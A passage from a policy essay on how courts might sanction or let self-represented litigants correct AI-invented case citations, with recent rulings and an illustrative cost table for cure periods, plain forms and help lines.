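In *Geddes v. Loancare* (2026), a California case, the defendants accused a plaintiff without a lawyer of manufacturing quotations, and the judge ordered her to respond. Deleting the quotations wouldn't have given the defendants back the time they spent checking them.

Rodriguez (2026), in an article on Rule 11, notes that judges now recognize several signs of AI error, including citations to nonexistent or overruled cases. For a wrong page number or an outdated case, a corrected page should be enough. A filer who cited an invented case should have to withdraw it and any argument that depends on it, say where it came from, and give the other side more time. If she does all that within 21 days, a first offense needn't lead to a fine, but the opponent should still be able to ask for the cost of searching for the case, up to what the filer can pay.

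Some judges already come close to allowing one correction per case for invented authorities. In *Prescott v. Beall* (2025), the Rhode Island case, the judge found miscitations and invented quotations in several filings by a defendant without a lawyer. The defendant admitted that they came from AI, and the judge imposed no fine. Paul Kimmel, a defendant without a lawyer in Michigan, kept filing misleading papers after a warning in August 2025, and the judge ordered him to pay $2,900 that December, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025).

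The Colorado court handled a first offense differently. *AI sanction cases archive* (2025), a digest of rulings, records that in the case that led to the October 2025 order, the court struck the plaintiffs' problematic filings and required them to attach a detailed certification to future ones. This puts the burden of certifying only on people who have already filed false citations, but it does nothing to prevent the first false citation.

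Under 2026 guidelines from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, sanctions are to be proportionate to the conduct, but disclosing the use of an AI tool doesn't excuse inaccuracies or cure violations.

### The worked example again

In the earlier invented example, a first-time filer had 7.5 hours of work per filing. Suppose that a plain form with a help number cuts the time she needs to learn the rule, which is spread over two filings, from 3 hours to 0.5. Suppose also that a cure period cuts the time she loses to an error from 20 hours to 1, while her chance of an error stays at 15%. These numbers are also invented for illustration.

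| First-time filer, hours per filing | Learning | Checking | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Plain form only | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 6.25 |
| Cure period only | 1.5 | 3 | 0.15 | 4.65 |
| Both | 0.25 | 3 | 0.15 | 3.4 |

With both measures, the first-time filer's total time falls by more than half, to 3.4 hours, 3 of which go to checking. That is about 9 times the 0.37 hours the lawyer in the example needs, down from about 20 times. If the filer's answer cites no cases and needs no checking, complying takes her 24 minutes.

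The cure period saves her more than the form does, but only because her chance of making an error is high in the example. If it were 1%, the cure period would save about 11 minutes and the form would still save an hour and a quarter. A better form should also reduce errors, which the table does not include.

The table understates her total hours if invented cases don't qualify for the quick correction. If 10 of the 15 percentage points are missing certificates, which take an hour each to fix, and 5 are false citations, which still take 20 hours each, she can expect to spend 1.1 hours on errors and 4.35 hours in total.

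There is a good reason to accept that higher figure. Checking takes her three hours, so if every error took only one hour to fix, she would save time by never checking, however likely she was to get caught. A court that made invented cases as easy to fix as missing forms would encourage people to file first and check later, at the opponent's expense.

### What the measures would cost a court

None of the studies estimates what these measures would cost for an AI certificate. A plain form is probably the cheapest, because a court writes it once and can test it with a free tool and a few volunteers. Removing a formality can cost even less. Rogus notes that federal courts and several states no longer require people to notarize court documents, and infers that courts run just as efficiently without notarization.

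A cure period takes court staff time for every defective filing. If 150 of 1,000 filings lacked a certificate and each notice took a clerk 20 minutes to send and track, the court would spend 50 hours. The filers would save 2,850 hours at the example's rate of 19 hours each. Opponents would bear some of the burden, since up to 150 cases might be delayed by as long as three weeks. J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders Decreased Failure to Appear in Court* describes the New York forms and texts as low-cost, though a court without a messaging system would have to buy one.

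A help line is more expensive because it needs staff. If 300 of those 1,000 filers called for 15 minutes each, the calls would take 75 hours, plus interpreters' time. Help with checking would take far more time. A librarian with a paid database might need an hour to look up ten cases and read the relevant pages, or 1,000 hours for 1,000 filings. That is 20 times the staff time needed for the cure notices, but it is the only item on the list that would reduce the three hours of checking. Court staff also can't usually give legal advice, so a librarian could tell a litigant that a case exists and show her the passage, but might not be able to say whether it supports her argument.
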